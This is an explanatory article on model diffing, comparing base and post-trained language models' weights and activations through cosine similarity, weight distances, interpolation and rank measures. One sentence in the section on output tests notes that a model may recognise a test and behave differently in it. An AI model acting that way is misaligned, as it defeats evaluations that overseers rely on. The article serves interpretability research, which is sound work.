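# How similar base and post-trained language models are inside: evidence from model diffing

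## Base models, post-trained models and ways to compare their insides

Developers train the language model behind a chatbot in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further to act as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. They release this post-trained model under a name such as "instruct" or "chat". It starts as an exact copy of the base model but ends up behaving very differently. Model diffing compares two models' internals to find what differs between them, and researchers mostly apply it to pairs of base and post-trained models.

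### From base model to assistant

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how post-training changes behaviour with one unfinished sentence: "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues it with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations, a deadline in an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same Llama model, generates only a statement that Bush was president in 2006 and the dates of his two terms.

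Both models produce the right name immediately, so the base model already had this fact. Post-training visibly changed the behaviour around it, though this is only one example picked for a textbook. Lambert writes that a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because it is extending a pattern of questions. Base models don't always run on, though. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) note that base models' responses are often shorter and less structured than those of instruction-tuned models.

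Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers train the model on example conversations with the same next-token objective as in pretraining, so it learns to imitate the answers. They also choose a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each user and assistant turn begins and ends. These tokens are mostly new to the model, because a base model has only a few special tokens, such as one for the start of a text and one for its end.

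Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a chosen one and a rejected one. The model trains to lower this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)] − β log [p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and p_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, often the SFT model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developers choose. Before the first training step p equals p_ref, so the expression inside σ is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β = 1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the expression becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes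 in log-probability, so it also falls when both answers become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and is trained to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a reward model (a second network trained on human preferences) or from a check that the answer is correct, as in mathematics. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of its starting point, which helps keep its behaviour close to where it began.

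The amount of post-training varies widely between models. Tülu 3 went through SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and reinforcement learning on some ten thousand prompts. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, used 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning at about 5% of the total compute and expects post-training compute to keep growing. Comparing a base model with the final release shows the combined effect of every stage. Separating the stages is possible only if the developer has published the checkpoints in between.

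### Two comparisons that outputs cannot settle

One comparison looks at the same model before and after post-training to find what changed inside it. Suppose a base model continues a request for a poison recipe with something like a recipe, while its post-trained version refuses. Post-training may have created an internal marker of harmfulness that the base model lacked, or it may have only connected an existing marker to refusal. Either change could produce the same outputs.

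The other comparison takes two post-trained models that started from different bases, say one from Meta's Llama and one from Google's Gemma, and that now give similar answers after similar post-training. This is behavioural convergence, and the similar outputs can be misleading. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that two models with identical input–output behaviour may run radically different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. For example, two assistants might refuse the same thousand dangerous requests, one because it reacts to harmfulness and the other because it reacts to words like "bomb". The difference would show up only on a request such as how to make a bath bomb, which the second assistant would be more likely to refuse.

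A better output test can reveal a difference between two models, but somebody has to think of testing for that difference first. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard evaluations cover only the capabilities and dispositions their designers had in mind. Barez and colleagues add that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Output tests are still the only way to establish that two models behave alike.

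The term "model diffing" is used loosely. Kempf and colleagues use it for methods that search for systematic differences between two models' behaviour, including some that work on the text the models write. The two questions above concern the narrower sense, a comparison of internals. Much of this work sorts representations into those that both versions share and those that only one has, often with learned dictionaries of features such as sparse autoencoders and crosscoders. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) objects that such methods assume the difference between two models lies at the level of single linear features, whereas it may lie at a higher level, for instance in when a model uses an ability it already had.

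### What there is to compare

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, about 405 billion of them in the Llama model above. Post-training starts from the base model's weights and normally keeps their layout, so every weight in the post-trained model has a counterpart in the base model. Subtracting the base weights from the post-trained weights gives the weight update. This subtraction is meaningless for models with different bases, even if their matrices have the same shape, because there is no reason to expect weights in the same position to do the same job after separate pretraining runs.

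Activations are the numbers a model computes with its weights as it processes a particular text. The model splits the text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has a vector of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. The layer reads this vector and adds to it twice, first the output of its attention mechanism, which brings in information from other positions, and then the output of a block called the MLP, which works on each position separately. A 20-token prompt in a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers produces 640 of these vectors, or about 2.6 million numbers. When the base and post-trained models process the same text, each vector in one model can be compared with its counterpart in the other.

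The result of a comparison can depend heavily on which token position is examined. In the language models discussed here, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the answer is read from the last position after the final layer. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that when a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text. In a chat prompt, those include the template tokens. Two models could therefore process the text itself in the same way and still differ a few tokens later. The choice of input is also awkward. A base model given a chat template receives tokens it has had little or no training on, but if only the post-trained model gets the template, the two models' inputs differ.

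A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property varies. The usual recipe for finding one is a difference in means. To get a refusal direction, researchers average the activations over prompts that the model refuses, average them again over matched prompts that it answers, and subtract:

refusal direction = mean activation (refused prompts) − mean activation (answered prompts)

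The inner product of a new activation with this vector measures how far the activation lies along the direction. The idea that a property corresponds to a single direction is a working assumption. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which moves a model towards or away from refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal, and may not capture all of it.

### Cosine similarity and KL divergence

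Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). If a harm direction is (3, 4) in a base model and (4, 3) in its post-trained version, the inner product is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. If the post-trained direction were (6, 8), the cosine would be 1 although the vector would be twice as long, so the strength can change a lot even when the cosine is high.

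Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, so intuition from two dimensions is misleading. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.3 may look like weak agreement, but it is far larger than chance would produce.

KL divergence compares two probability distributions, such as the next-token predictions of two models on the same text. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all outcomes, of P × log(P/Q). Suppose that after some prompt only two tokens are possible. The base model gives each 50%, and the post-trained model gives them 90% and 10%. With the post-trained model as P, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. With the roles swapped, it is 0.51, so anyone quoting a KL value has to say which model is P. The value is 0 only when the distributions are identical,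 and it is large when P gives substantial probability to an outcome that is very unlikely under Q. The penalty in reinforcement learning is normally this quantity, with the model in training as P and its starting point as Q.

KL divergence measures how much outputs differ, but researchers also use it to study a model's internals by changing something inside the model and measuring how much its predictions shift.

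### Linear probes and activation patching

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. To build one for truth, researchers feed the model statements known to be true or false, record the activation h at one layer and position for each, and fit a vector w and a number b so that w·h + b is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. They then test the probe on statements not used to fit it. Because w is a direction, researchers can compare two models' probes by cosine similarity, or train a probe on the base model's activations and apply it unchanged to the post-trained model's. A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can extract the information from the activations. According to Barez and colleagues, showing that the model uses this information requires intervening on the direction and observing a change in behaviour.

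Activation patching is an intervention that replaces some of one model's activations with another's. Researchers run one model on a prompt and store its activations, then run the other on the same prompt, overwrite its activation at a chosen layer and position with the stored one, and finish the run. Suppose a post-trained model refuses a request but complies when researchers replace its activations at the template tokens of one middle layer with the base model's. Then the replaced activations carried something the refusal depended on. Repeating the swap across layers and positions maps where the difference between the models lies. A swap with no effect is harder to interpret, because a transformer can hold the same information in several places. The method also requires both models to use the same coordinates for their activations. A base model and its post-trained version more or less do,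 but models built from different base models don't, so patching between them requires learning a translation first.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Most work comparing models before and after post-training starts from what Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for what post-training does, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They reasoned that if post-training mostly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough. To test this, they fine-tuned a LLaMa base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training. Of these examples, 750 came from community websites and collections such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and 250 were written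 by hand or taken from an existing task collection. People then compared the model's answers with those of commercial assistants, and Zhou and colleagues took the results as strong support for the hypothesis.

The superficial alignment hypothesis has become harder to defend as a general claim about post-training. Lambert calls it wrong, although he thinks that the base model sets most of a final model's potential. Base models can now learn long chains of reasoning from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and then score higher on many other reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. According to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), the studies supporting the hypothesis show that superficial methods can get a model some of the way to being an assistant, but don't measure how much of ordinary alignment is superficial.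 *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that nobody had precisely defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so supporters could argue from three different facts: that few examples are enough, that changing few parameters is enough, or that a good prompt is enough.

All of that evidence is about behaviour. Laubrock takes the hypothesis to imply that post-training leaves a model's internal representations largely intact and changes the readout, the way the model turns represented information into an answer. If so, a probe trained on the base model should keep working on the post-trained one, directions for truth or harm should have a cosine near 1 between the two models, and activations at the positions of the user's text should be nearly interchangeable. A property that probes can find only in the post-trained model would count against the hypothesis,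 but because its definition includes "almost entirely", it is unclear how many such properties would refute it.

If post-training leaves representations unchanged, then two assistants built on different base models should keep whatever internal differences pretraining gave them, even if they have come to give similar answers. There may be few such differences, since developers pretrain on much of the same web text.

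The size of a weight update is weaker evidence. It does not by itself show whether post-training changed the model's representations or how they are read out, because a small update could in principle change something important and a large one could be mostly noise. It is still the easiest thing to measure, since it requires only the two sets of weights and no prompts or labels.

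## How far post-training moves the weights

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared base and instruct weights in eight pairs of open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B families. Post-training changed nearly every tensor (an array of weights), but usually by only a few per cent. All 291 tensors differ in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, 337 of 339 differ, and the two that match are small bias vectors.

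The study is a preprint by a single researcher, and its models have at most 8 billion parameters. None is a reasoning model trained with heavy reinforcement learning, like DeepSeek R1, so the results may not carry over to such models. Wang's goal was to let several versions of a model share parts of their weights in the memory of one graphics card.

### Block cosine and relative distance

Wang's unit is the block, which is one layer of the network with its attention matrices, its MLP matrices and a few short normalisation vectors. For each of these, Wang computes the cosine similarity between the base and instruct weights, and the relative distance between them:

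relative distance = ‖W_instruct − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

Here ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Wang then averages each number over the block, so a short normalisation vector counts as much as a matrix with millions of entries.

A matrix with only two entries, (3, 4), has length 5. If post-training turns it into (3.4, 3.7), the update is (0.4, −0.3), which has length 0.5, so the relative distance is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. The cosine between the original and updated matrices is 25 / (5 × 5.025) = 0.995. Unlike the cosine, the relative distance also reflects changes in length.

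These are the results for the eight pairs, with the smallest mean distance first. The last column comes from a formula explained below, not from the study.

| Base and instruct pair | Blocks | Distance, range over blocks | Distance, mean | Cosine, as reported | Cosine, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 | 0.004–0.01 | 0.006 | above 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.011 | above 0.999 | 1.000 |
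| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.015 | above 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.045 | above 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.045 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 0.04–0.08 | 0.049 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.110 | 0.991–0.995 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.156 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.988 |

Wang's abstract puts the distance below 0.13, which is wrong for Llama-3.2-1B. An appendix also lists different means for three of the pairs: 0.016 for Mistral, 0.007 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.122 for Llama-3.2-1B. By these figures, Mistral no longer has the smallest update. The rough sizes are probably right, but I would not rely on the exact ranking or the 26-fold gap between the top and bottom rows.

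### Why the cosines are so high

The cosines follow almost entirely from the distances. Suppose an update D is at right angles to the weights W, and its length is e times theirs. Then W · D = 0, so W · (W + D) = ‖W‖². By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖W + D‖ = ‖W‖ × √(1 + e²). Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives

cosine = ‖W‖² / (‖W‖ × ‖W‖ × √(1 + e²)) = 1 / √(1 + e²)

The formula gives a cosine of 0.999 for e = 0.045 and 0.988 for e = 0.156. The right angle is a reasonable assumption because unrelated directions are almost perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. The formula's values are within 0.007 of every cosine that Wang reports. The fit is worst for Llama-3.2-1B, where the appendix's distance of 0.122 would give 0.993, inside the reported range.

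For small e, the cosine is about 1 − e²/2, so an update has to reach 14% of the length of the weights before the cosine drops to 0.99. Random noise of the same length would give the same cosine. High cosines are therefore evidence only that the update is small, though Wang treats them as a sign that post-training is a "structured perturbation" that preserves each block's geometry.

### Small updates and behaviour

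A small weight update can still have a large effect on a model's performance. Wang replaced blocks of eight instruct models with the base models' blocks and measured how much of their scores remained on four multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Five models kept at least 94% of their score on every benchmark. The other three each had one larger drop: Mistral fell from 59.3% to 51.7% on ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-2B from 56.9% to 51.7% on MMLU, and Llama-3.2-1B from 48.3% to 39.9% on MMLU with only 6 of its 16 blocks replaced.

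These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense that a base model already has, so free-form answers are better for detecting what post-training adds. Wang replaced every block in Mistral's instruct model with the base model's and tested it on 12 prompts. The output stayed coherent but went back to continuing the text, as a base model does. The test is tiny, but the result was almost certain because the two models differ only by the update. The changes that make Mistral's instruct model answer a prompt rather than continue it are therefore contained in an update about 1% of the length of its weights.

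### Why some updates are larger

Wang suggests that larger updates go with smaller models, heavier reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and older models. Qwen2.5-0.5B moved three to four times as far as the 3B and 7B models. Mistral's post-training was mostly SFT, while Llama 3.2 went through heavier RLHF. The mean distance fell from 0.610 for the first Gemma 2B model to 0.049 for Gemma-2-2B, and from 0.140 for version 0.1 of Mistral 7B to 0.006 for version 0.3. Llama hardly changed over a similar period (0.052 for Llama-2-7B, 0.045 for Llama-3.1-8B), and then the distance rose to 0.110 and 0.156 for the small Llama 3.2 models.

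The Llama 3.2 models are smaller and newer than Llama-3.1-8B and were trained with a different recipe, so the table cannot show which of these differences made their updates larger. Wang acknowledges that differences in architecture and data confound all of these comparisons.

Pairs with larger updates gained more on MMLU from post-training (r = 0.819 over the eight pairs). The Llama 3.2 models and Gemma-2-2B gained 5 to 9 points, while Mistral and the larger Qwen models stayed flat or lost a little. But eight pairs is a very small sample, and three of the larger gains came from small models, which may have had more room to improve.

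More fine-tuning data moves the weights further, at least for SFT on one dataset. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of Alpaca, a set of example instructions and answers, changing only the amount of data. Ordinary similarity scores barely moved, staying at 0.998 or above. They also used a much more sensitive score, which measures how far the 256 directions in which each weight matrix writes most strongly have rotated from the base model's set. It uses only the three worst-aligned directions in the three worst layers, and 1 means no rotation while 0 means a right angle. This score fell steadily as the amount of data grew, from 0.976 to 0.935, 0.903 and 0.889.

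On the same score, Llama-3.1-8B and its official instruct version get 0.814, Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version 0.823, and Qwen3-4B and its instruct version only 0.208, although their ordinary scores are all 0.997 or higher. The score is designed to measure the worst case. Directions close to the 256th place often have nearly equal strength, so a tiny update can replace one in the set with another perpendicular to it. A low score therefore shows that something moved, but the change may not be important.

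### Where in the network the change sits

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (*Weight Patching*, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned weights layer by layer and found larger average changes in the MLP than in attention, with the largest in the MLP's gating weights. In these models, each hidden unit of the MLP, or neuron, multiplies two numbers computed from the residual stream. One acts as a gate that can let the other through or shut it off, so changing the gating weights changes when a neuron is active.

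Sun and colleagues point out that the size of a weight change doesn't show its causal effect, so they also copied the weights of individual neurons and attention heads from the instruct model into the base model. They checked whether this restored a direction in the activations that marks the presence of an instruction, such as to answer entirely in capital letters. Copying neurons in the early layers restored it best. Attention heads in the middle layers mattered once the direction was present, but copying their weights alone did little to create it.

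Copying only the top 5% of heads and neurons gave the base model a substantial part of the instruct model's ability to follow such instructions. This suggests that much of the weight update is unnecessary for this behaviour, though Sun and colleagues studied only the six kinds of instruction for which they could find a reliable direction.

Where the weights rotate most also depends on the training method. Chen and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained from the same starting weights on the same data with different algorithms. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the largest rotation was in the attention matrices that compute queries, which determine what each position looks for at other positions. With RAFT, which fine-tunes on the answers that a reward model scores highest, the largest rotation was in the MLP. DPO rotated the weights very little anywhere.

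For Gemma-2-2B, which later comparisons use heavily, the evidence on which layers change most is inconsistent. Wang reports that the relative distance from the base model peaks at about 0.06 in the middle blocks and falls to 0.022 towards the end of the network, but also that cosine similarity to the base model falls steadily with depth. These results can't both be right, because a small relative distance implies a high cosine similarity.

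### Walking from the instruct model to the base model

Distance alone doesn't show whether the weights between two models also make a working model. Networks that start from the same weights and train separately often have a straight path between them along which the loss stays low. Wang tested this by mixing the two sets of weights:

W(α) = α × W_base + (1 − α) × W_instruct

The interpolated weights are the instruct model's at α = 0 and the base model's at α = 1. Wang moved α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, first for one block at a time and then for all blocks together. At each step, Wang measured the loss on 24 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens each. The loss, in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

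Four pairs (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) had no loss barrier. Moving a single block never raised the loss by more than 0.0062 nats, an increase that lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 0.6%. Moving all the blocks together toward the base weights lowered the loss steadily, by a total of 0.04 to 0.09 nats. This drop is unsurprising, because the base model was trained only to predict text like that used to measure the loss.

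In Llama-3.2-1B, by contrast, moving the first block alone raised the loss by about 0.15 nats and moving the last block alone raised it by 2.76, while the loss stayed flat or fell for each of the 14 blocks in between. When Wang moved all the blocks together, the loss rose from 3.22 nats at the instruct weights to 5.91 at the base weights, making the correct token about 15 times less likely.

Wang interprets this as a barrier, but the loss of 5.91 nats at the base end is suspiciously high for a working language model. A base model should predict Wikipedia text about as well as its instruct version, as the other four do. Wang describes mixing only the blocks, so the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions probably kept their instruct values. If so, the model at the base end combined base blocks with instruct input and output layers, which were never trained together.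 Its high loss would then show that the base model's last block doesn't fit the instruct model's output layers, not that there is a barrier between two good models.

### Continued pretraining

Developers also make specialised models by continued pretraining, in which they train a base model further to predict the next token on a large collection of, for example, code. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B this way from Qwen2.5-7B, then applied SFT. Wang found that its weights had moved far from those of Qwen2.5-7B, with a cosine of 0.637 and a relative distance of 0.831. Smaller Coder models and a 1.5B mathematics model had cosines between 0.53 and 0.75.

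Wang's distances for the smaller models are harder to interpret, so the cosines are safer to compare. Coder-1.5B has a cosine of 0.70 and a distance of 0.36, but two matrices of equal length with a cosine of 0.70 are √(2 − 2 × 0.70) = 0.77 times that length apart. Wang may have divided by the sum of the two lengths here, which would halve the result to 0.39.

The loss also rose much more along the paths back to the base than it did for the instruct models. Replacing Coder-1.5B's first block with the base model's raised the loss by as much as 9.09 nats, and 27 of its 28 blocks had a barrier above 0.1 nats. For the mathematics model, the largest rise was 6.52 nats, and 10 of its 28 blocks had a barrier above 0.1 nats. The single-block measurements matter more here because the full-path measurements have the same problem as in Llama-3.2-1B.

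Wang concludes that continued pretraining takes a model out of its base's neighbourhood and that standard post-training does not, but adds that Qwen alone cannot establish this as a general rule. Wang's figures for the first Gemma 2B model give a reason to doubt it. The instruct version has a distance of 0.610 from its base, which would give a cosine of about 0.85 by the formula above. That is well outside the range of the eight pairs, and the study gives no explanation. The distance that training moves the weights may matter more than whether developers call it continued pretraining or post-training.

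### Models with separate pretraining

Weights differ even more between models that don't share a base. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (2025), Wang, Lan and colleagues subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B from those of three of its fine-tuned versions. The differences were small and clustered around zero. Subtracting the same Llama weights from those of three models in the Mistral-7B-v0.3 family, whose architecture is almost identical to Llama-3.1-8B's, gave much larger differences.

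They also counted how many bits differ, on average, between matching weights stored as 16-bit numbers. Two random 16-bit strings would differ in 8 bits on average. Pairs of models from different families differed in more than 6, and a cut-off of 4 separated same-family pairs from different-family pairs with 93.5% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues scored how similar the attention weights were in 27 pairs of models from different developers, using an existing method that first matches up the best-fitting layers. No pair scored above 0.009, while base and instruct pairs scored 0.997 or more.

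The score mostly reflects whether two models started from the same weights. Sharing a developer isn't enough to raise it. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same kind of architecture and training pipeline but scored 0.002. Among ten pairs of this sort, the only high score was 0.67, for Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B, perhaps because Mixtral inherited some of Mistral's weights.

These near-zero scores don't show that the models work differently, because a network can do exactly the same computation with its weights in another order. Shuffling an MLP's neurons and the weights applied to their outputs in the same way leaves the MLP's output unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry. Wang randomly shuffled the 8,960 neurons in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The block's outputs changed by less than 0.00001, which is rounding error, but the cosine between its MLP weights and those of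 the instruct model fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Shuffling attention heads in one block from each of three models lowered the cosine of the attention weights from 0.999 or more to between 0.07 and 0.15.

Wang runs this test to show that the high cosine between base and instruct models isn't automatic, since it depends on every neuron keeping its place. That's true, but we'd expect neurons to keep their places when training starts at the base model and moves the weights by a few per cent. The test is more informative for models with different bases. Llama and Gemma could have learned the same features of harm or refusal in different neurons, and their weights would then look unrelated.

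## What the shape of a weight update can and cannot show

The length of a weight update does not distinguish a small, targeted change from a diffuse one. Researchers therefore also study its shape, usually by measuring its rank, the number of independent directions it uses. If post-training mostly teaches a model a style of answering, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds, the update might use only a few directions, or it might leave the rank of the weights unchanged. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) checked what rank can show by taking the same measurements on random matrices and on models fine-tuned on text unrelated to alignment.

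Altaf did all the training on one small graphics card, so the newly trained models have 360 million and 500 million parameters. Altaf also measured thirteen released pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Five kinds of rank

The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of pieces. Each piece maps one input direction to one output direction, scaled by its singular value. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The squared singular values add up to the matrix's squared Frobenius norm, which researchers call its energy, so each piece contributes its squared singular value to the energy.

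The strict rank of an update is its number of nonzero singular values. Fine-tuning updates have full rank by this definition, so studies use softer measures. The table gives five of them, first for a made-up update with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1. The other columns give Altaf's averages, as fractions of the maximum rank, for an SFT update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, random noise of the same shape and the pretrained weights.

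| Measure | What it counts | Made-up update | SFT update | Noise | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values at least 1% as large as the top one | 101 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.976 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ q log q), where q is each singular value's share of their sum | 89 | 0.816 | 0.928 | 0.846 |
| Energy rank | Fewest directions that together hold 90% of the energy | 81 | 0.541 | 0.716 | 0.590 |
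| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ p², where p is each direction's share of the energy | 4 | 0.381 | 0.754 | 0.537 |
| Stable rank | Total energy divided by the energy of the top direction | 2 | 0.097 | 0.436 | 0.178 |

The made-up update has a stable rank of 2 but a threshold count of 101. Stable rank depends only on the top direction's share of the energy, which is half here, while the threshold count includes each of the 101 directions once, regardless of its share.

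The Qwen update has the same pattern in a milder form. By the threshold count, it is at 97% of full rank and hard to tell from noise, which is how Altaf first read it. But its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The top direction holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% in noise, and a long tail of weak directions holds most of the rest. The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cut-off. With a cut-off at 10% of the top singular value instead of 1%, the update's count is 18% below that of noise instead of 2%.

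None of these numbers means much without the value for noise, because noise doesn't score 1. For a random matrix with m rows and n columns, the stable rank is close to

mn / (√m + √n)²

For the 896 × 896 attention matrices in this model, random noise has a stable rank of about 896² / (4 × 896) = 224, a quarter of the maximum. For the larger 4,864 × 896 MLP matrices, it is 0.49 of the maximum. A stable rank of 0.2 of the maximum would therefore be close to noise in an attention matrix but far below it in an MLP matrix.

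### Fine-tuning on text without alignment content

The pretrained weights also fall well below noise, so falling below noise doesn't by itself make an update special. To test whether instruction data produces a distinctive update, Altaf trained two base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text with the same optimiser settings and number of tokens. The texts were 10,000 example instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each shuffled.

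Two further runs applied DPO to the Qwen model after SFT. One used 10,000 real preference pairs. The other used the same pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn.

| Training data | Stable rank, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stable rank, SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (SFT) | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
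| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| DPO, real preferences | 0.053 | not run |
| DPO, half the preferences swapped | 0.055 | not run |
| Random noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

On Qwen, the SFT, Wikipedia and code updates are statistically indistinguishable. On SmolLM2 they differ by far more than a change of random seed would explain, but SFT lies between Wikipedia and code. The code runs took far fewer optimiser steps because code files are long. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as SFT, the code update moved further from SFT (0.114 on Qwen and 0.042 on SmolLM2).

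Training on the scrambled text produced the most concentrated update in both models, with 9% of the energy in one direction on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. Altaf could not explain this. One possible reason was that the update mainly pushes the model towards frequent words, but the updates from instructions and code partly do that too.

In the DPO comparison, the model trained on real preferences picked the better answer in 65% of about 190 held-out pairs (74% in a repeat run), while the control was at chance, with 51%. But the two weight updates have the same length and almost the same stable rank. Their strongest directions overlap by 0.27, on a scale where 1 means identical, which is about as much as those of two DPO runs on real preferences (0.28). Some similarity is expected because the control shared half its pairs with the real run.

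The DPO result is weaker evidence than the SFT result because it comes from one small model that learned only modest preferences. The average training loss with real preferences was 0.69, which is the DPO loss before any training. Longer or stronger preference training might affect the shape of the weight update in ways that this run could not.

A concentrated update therefore doesn't indicate alignment training, since training on ordinary text or even nonsense also produces one. The update's directions hold more information about the training data than its shape does. In SmolLM2, the 16 strongest output directions of each update overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51 between runs on the same kind of data, but by only 0.12 to 0.13 between runs on different kinds, with about 0.02 expected by chance. These overlaps don't show what the directions do.

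### Thirteen released pairs and the stages of OLMo 2

The released models provide seven base and instruct pairs from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, three successive stages of OLMo 2 1B, and three Qwen models specialised in code or mathematics. By the threshold count, all thirteen updates are at 91–99% of full rank, but their stable ranks are 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The instruct models don't stand out from the specialists. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B has a more concentrated update than the instruct model from the same base (0.194 against 0.280), while Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B has a less concentrated update than its instruct counterpart (0.191 against 0.051).

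The Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints of OLMo 2 between the stages of post-training, so Altaf could measure each stage separately.

| Stage of OLMo 2 1B | Update length, relative to the weights | Entries exactly zero | Directions above rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 9.8% | 0.0% | not computed |
| SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 38.8% | 13% |
| DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 51.6% | 3% |

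SFT made nearly all of the change. The last two columns show a problem with measuring the later stages. Developers usually release weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so rounding can erase small changes. In Altaf's first training runs, which stored weights in this format, 77–98% of the weights never changed. OLMo 2's DPO and reinforcement learning stages changed the weights so little that much of the measured shape of those updates may be rounding error, and Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from them.

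The length of weight updates is still relevant to Wang's suggestion that heavier reinforcement learning from human feedback helps to explain why some instruct models lie further from their bases. In OLMo 2 1B, the two stages after SFT added almost nothing to the distance. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) found the same in twelve training sequences from eight model families, including OLMo 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Wherever reinforcement learning or DPO followed SFT, the later step was between 0.004 and 0.17 times as long as the whole update. The two steps were also nearly perpendicular in the part of the update that *GRRR* compared. By Pythagoras' theorem, a perpendicular step 0.17 times as long as the whole update makes that update only about 1.5% longer than the SFT step alone.

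These later steps are short partly because they start from a model that SFT has already moved. When Qi and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning starting from the same Qwen3-14B model, the two updates had nearly the same length and direction. They think the data and the amount of training matter more than the algorithm. Llama 3.2 had the largest updates in Wang's comparison, but it isn't among the models whose training stages were measured, so heavy preference training may have contributed to its large updates. Preference training is unlikely to explain large updates in general, though, and the amount of SFT is a better first guess.

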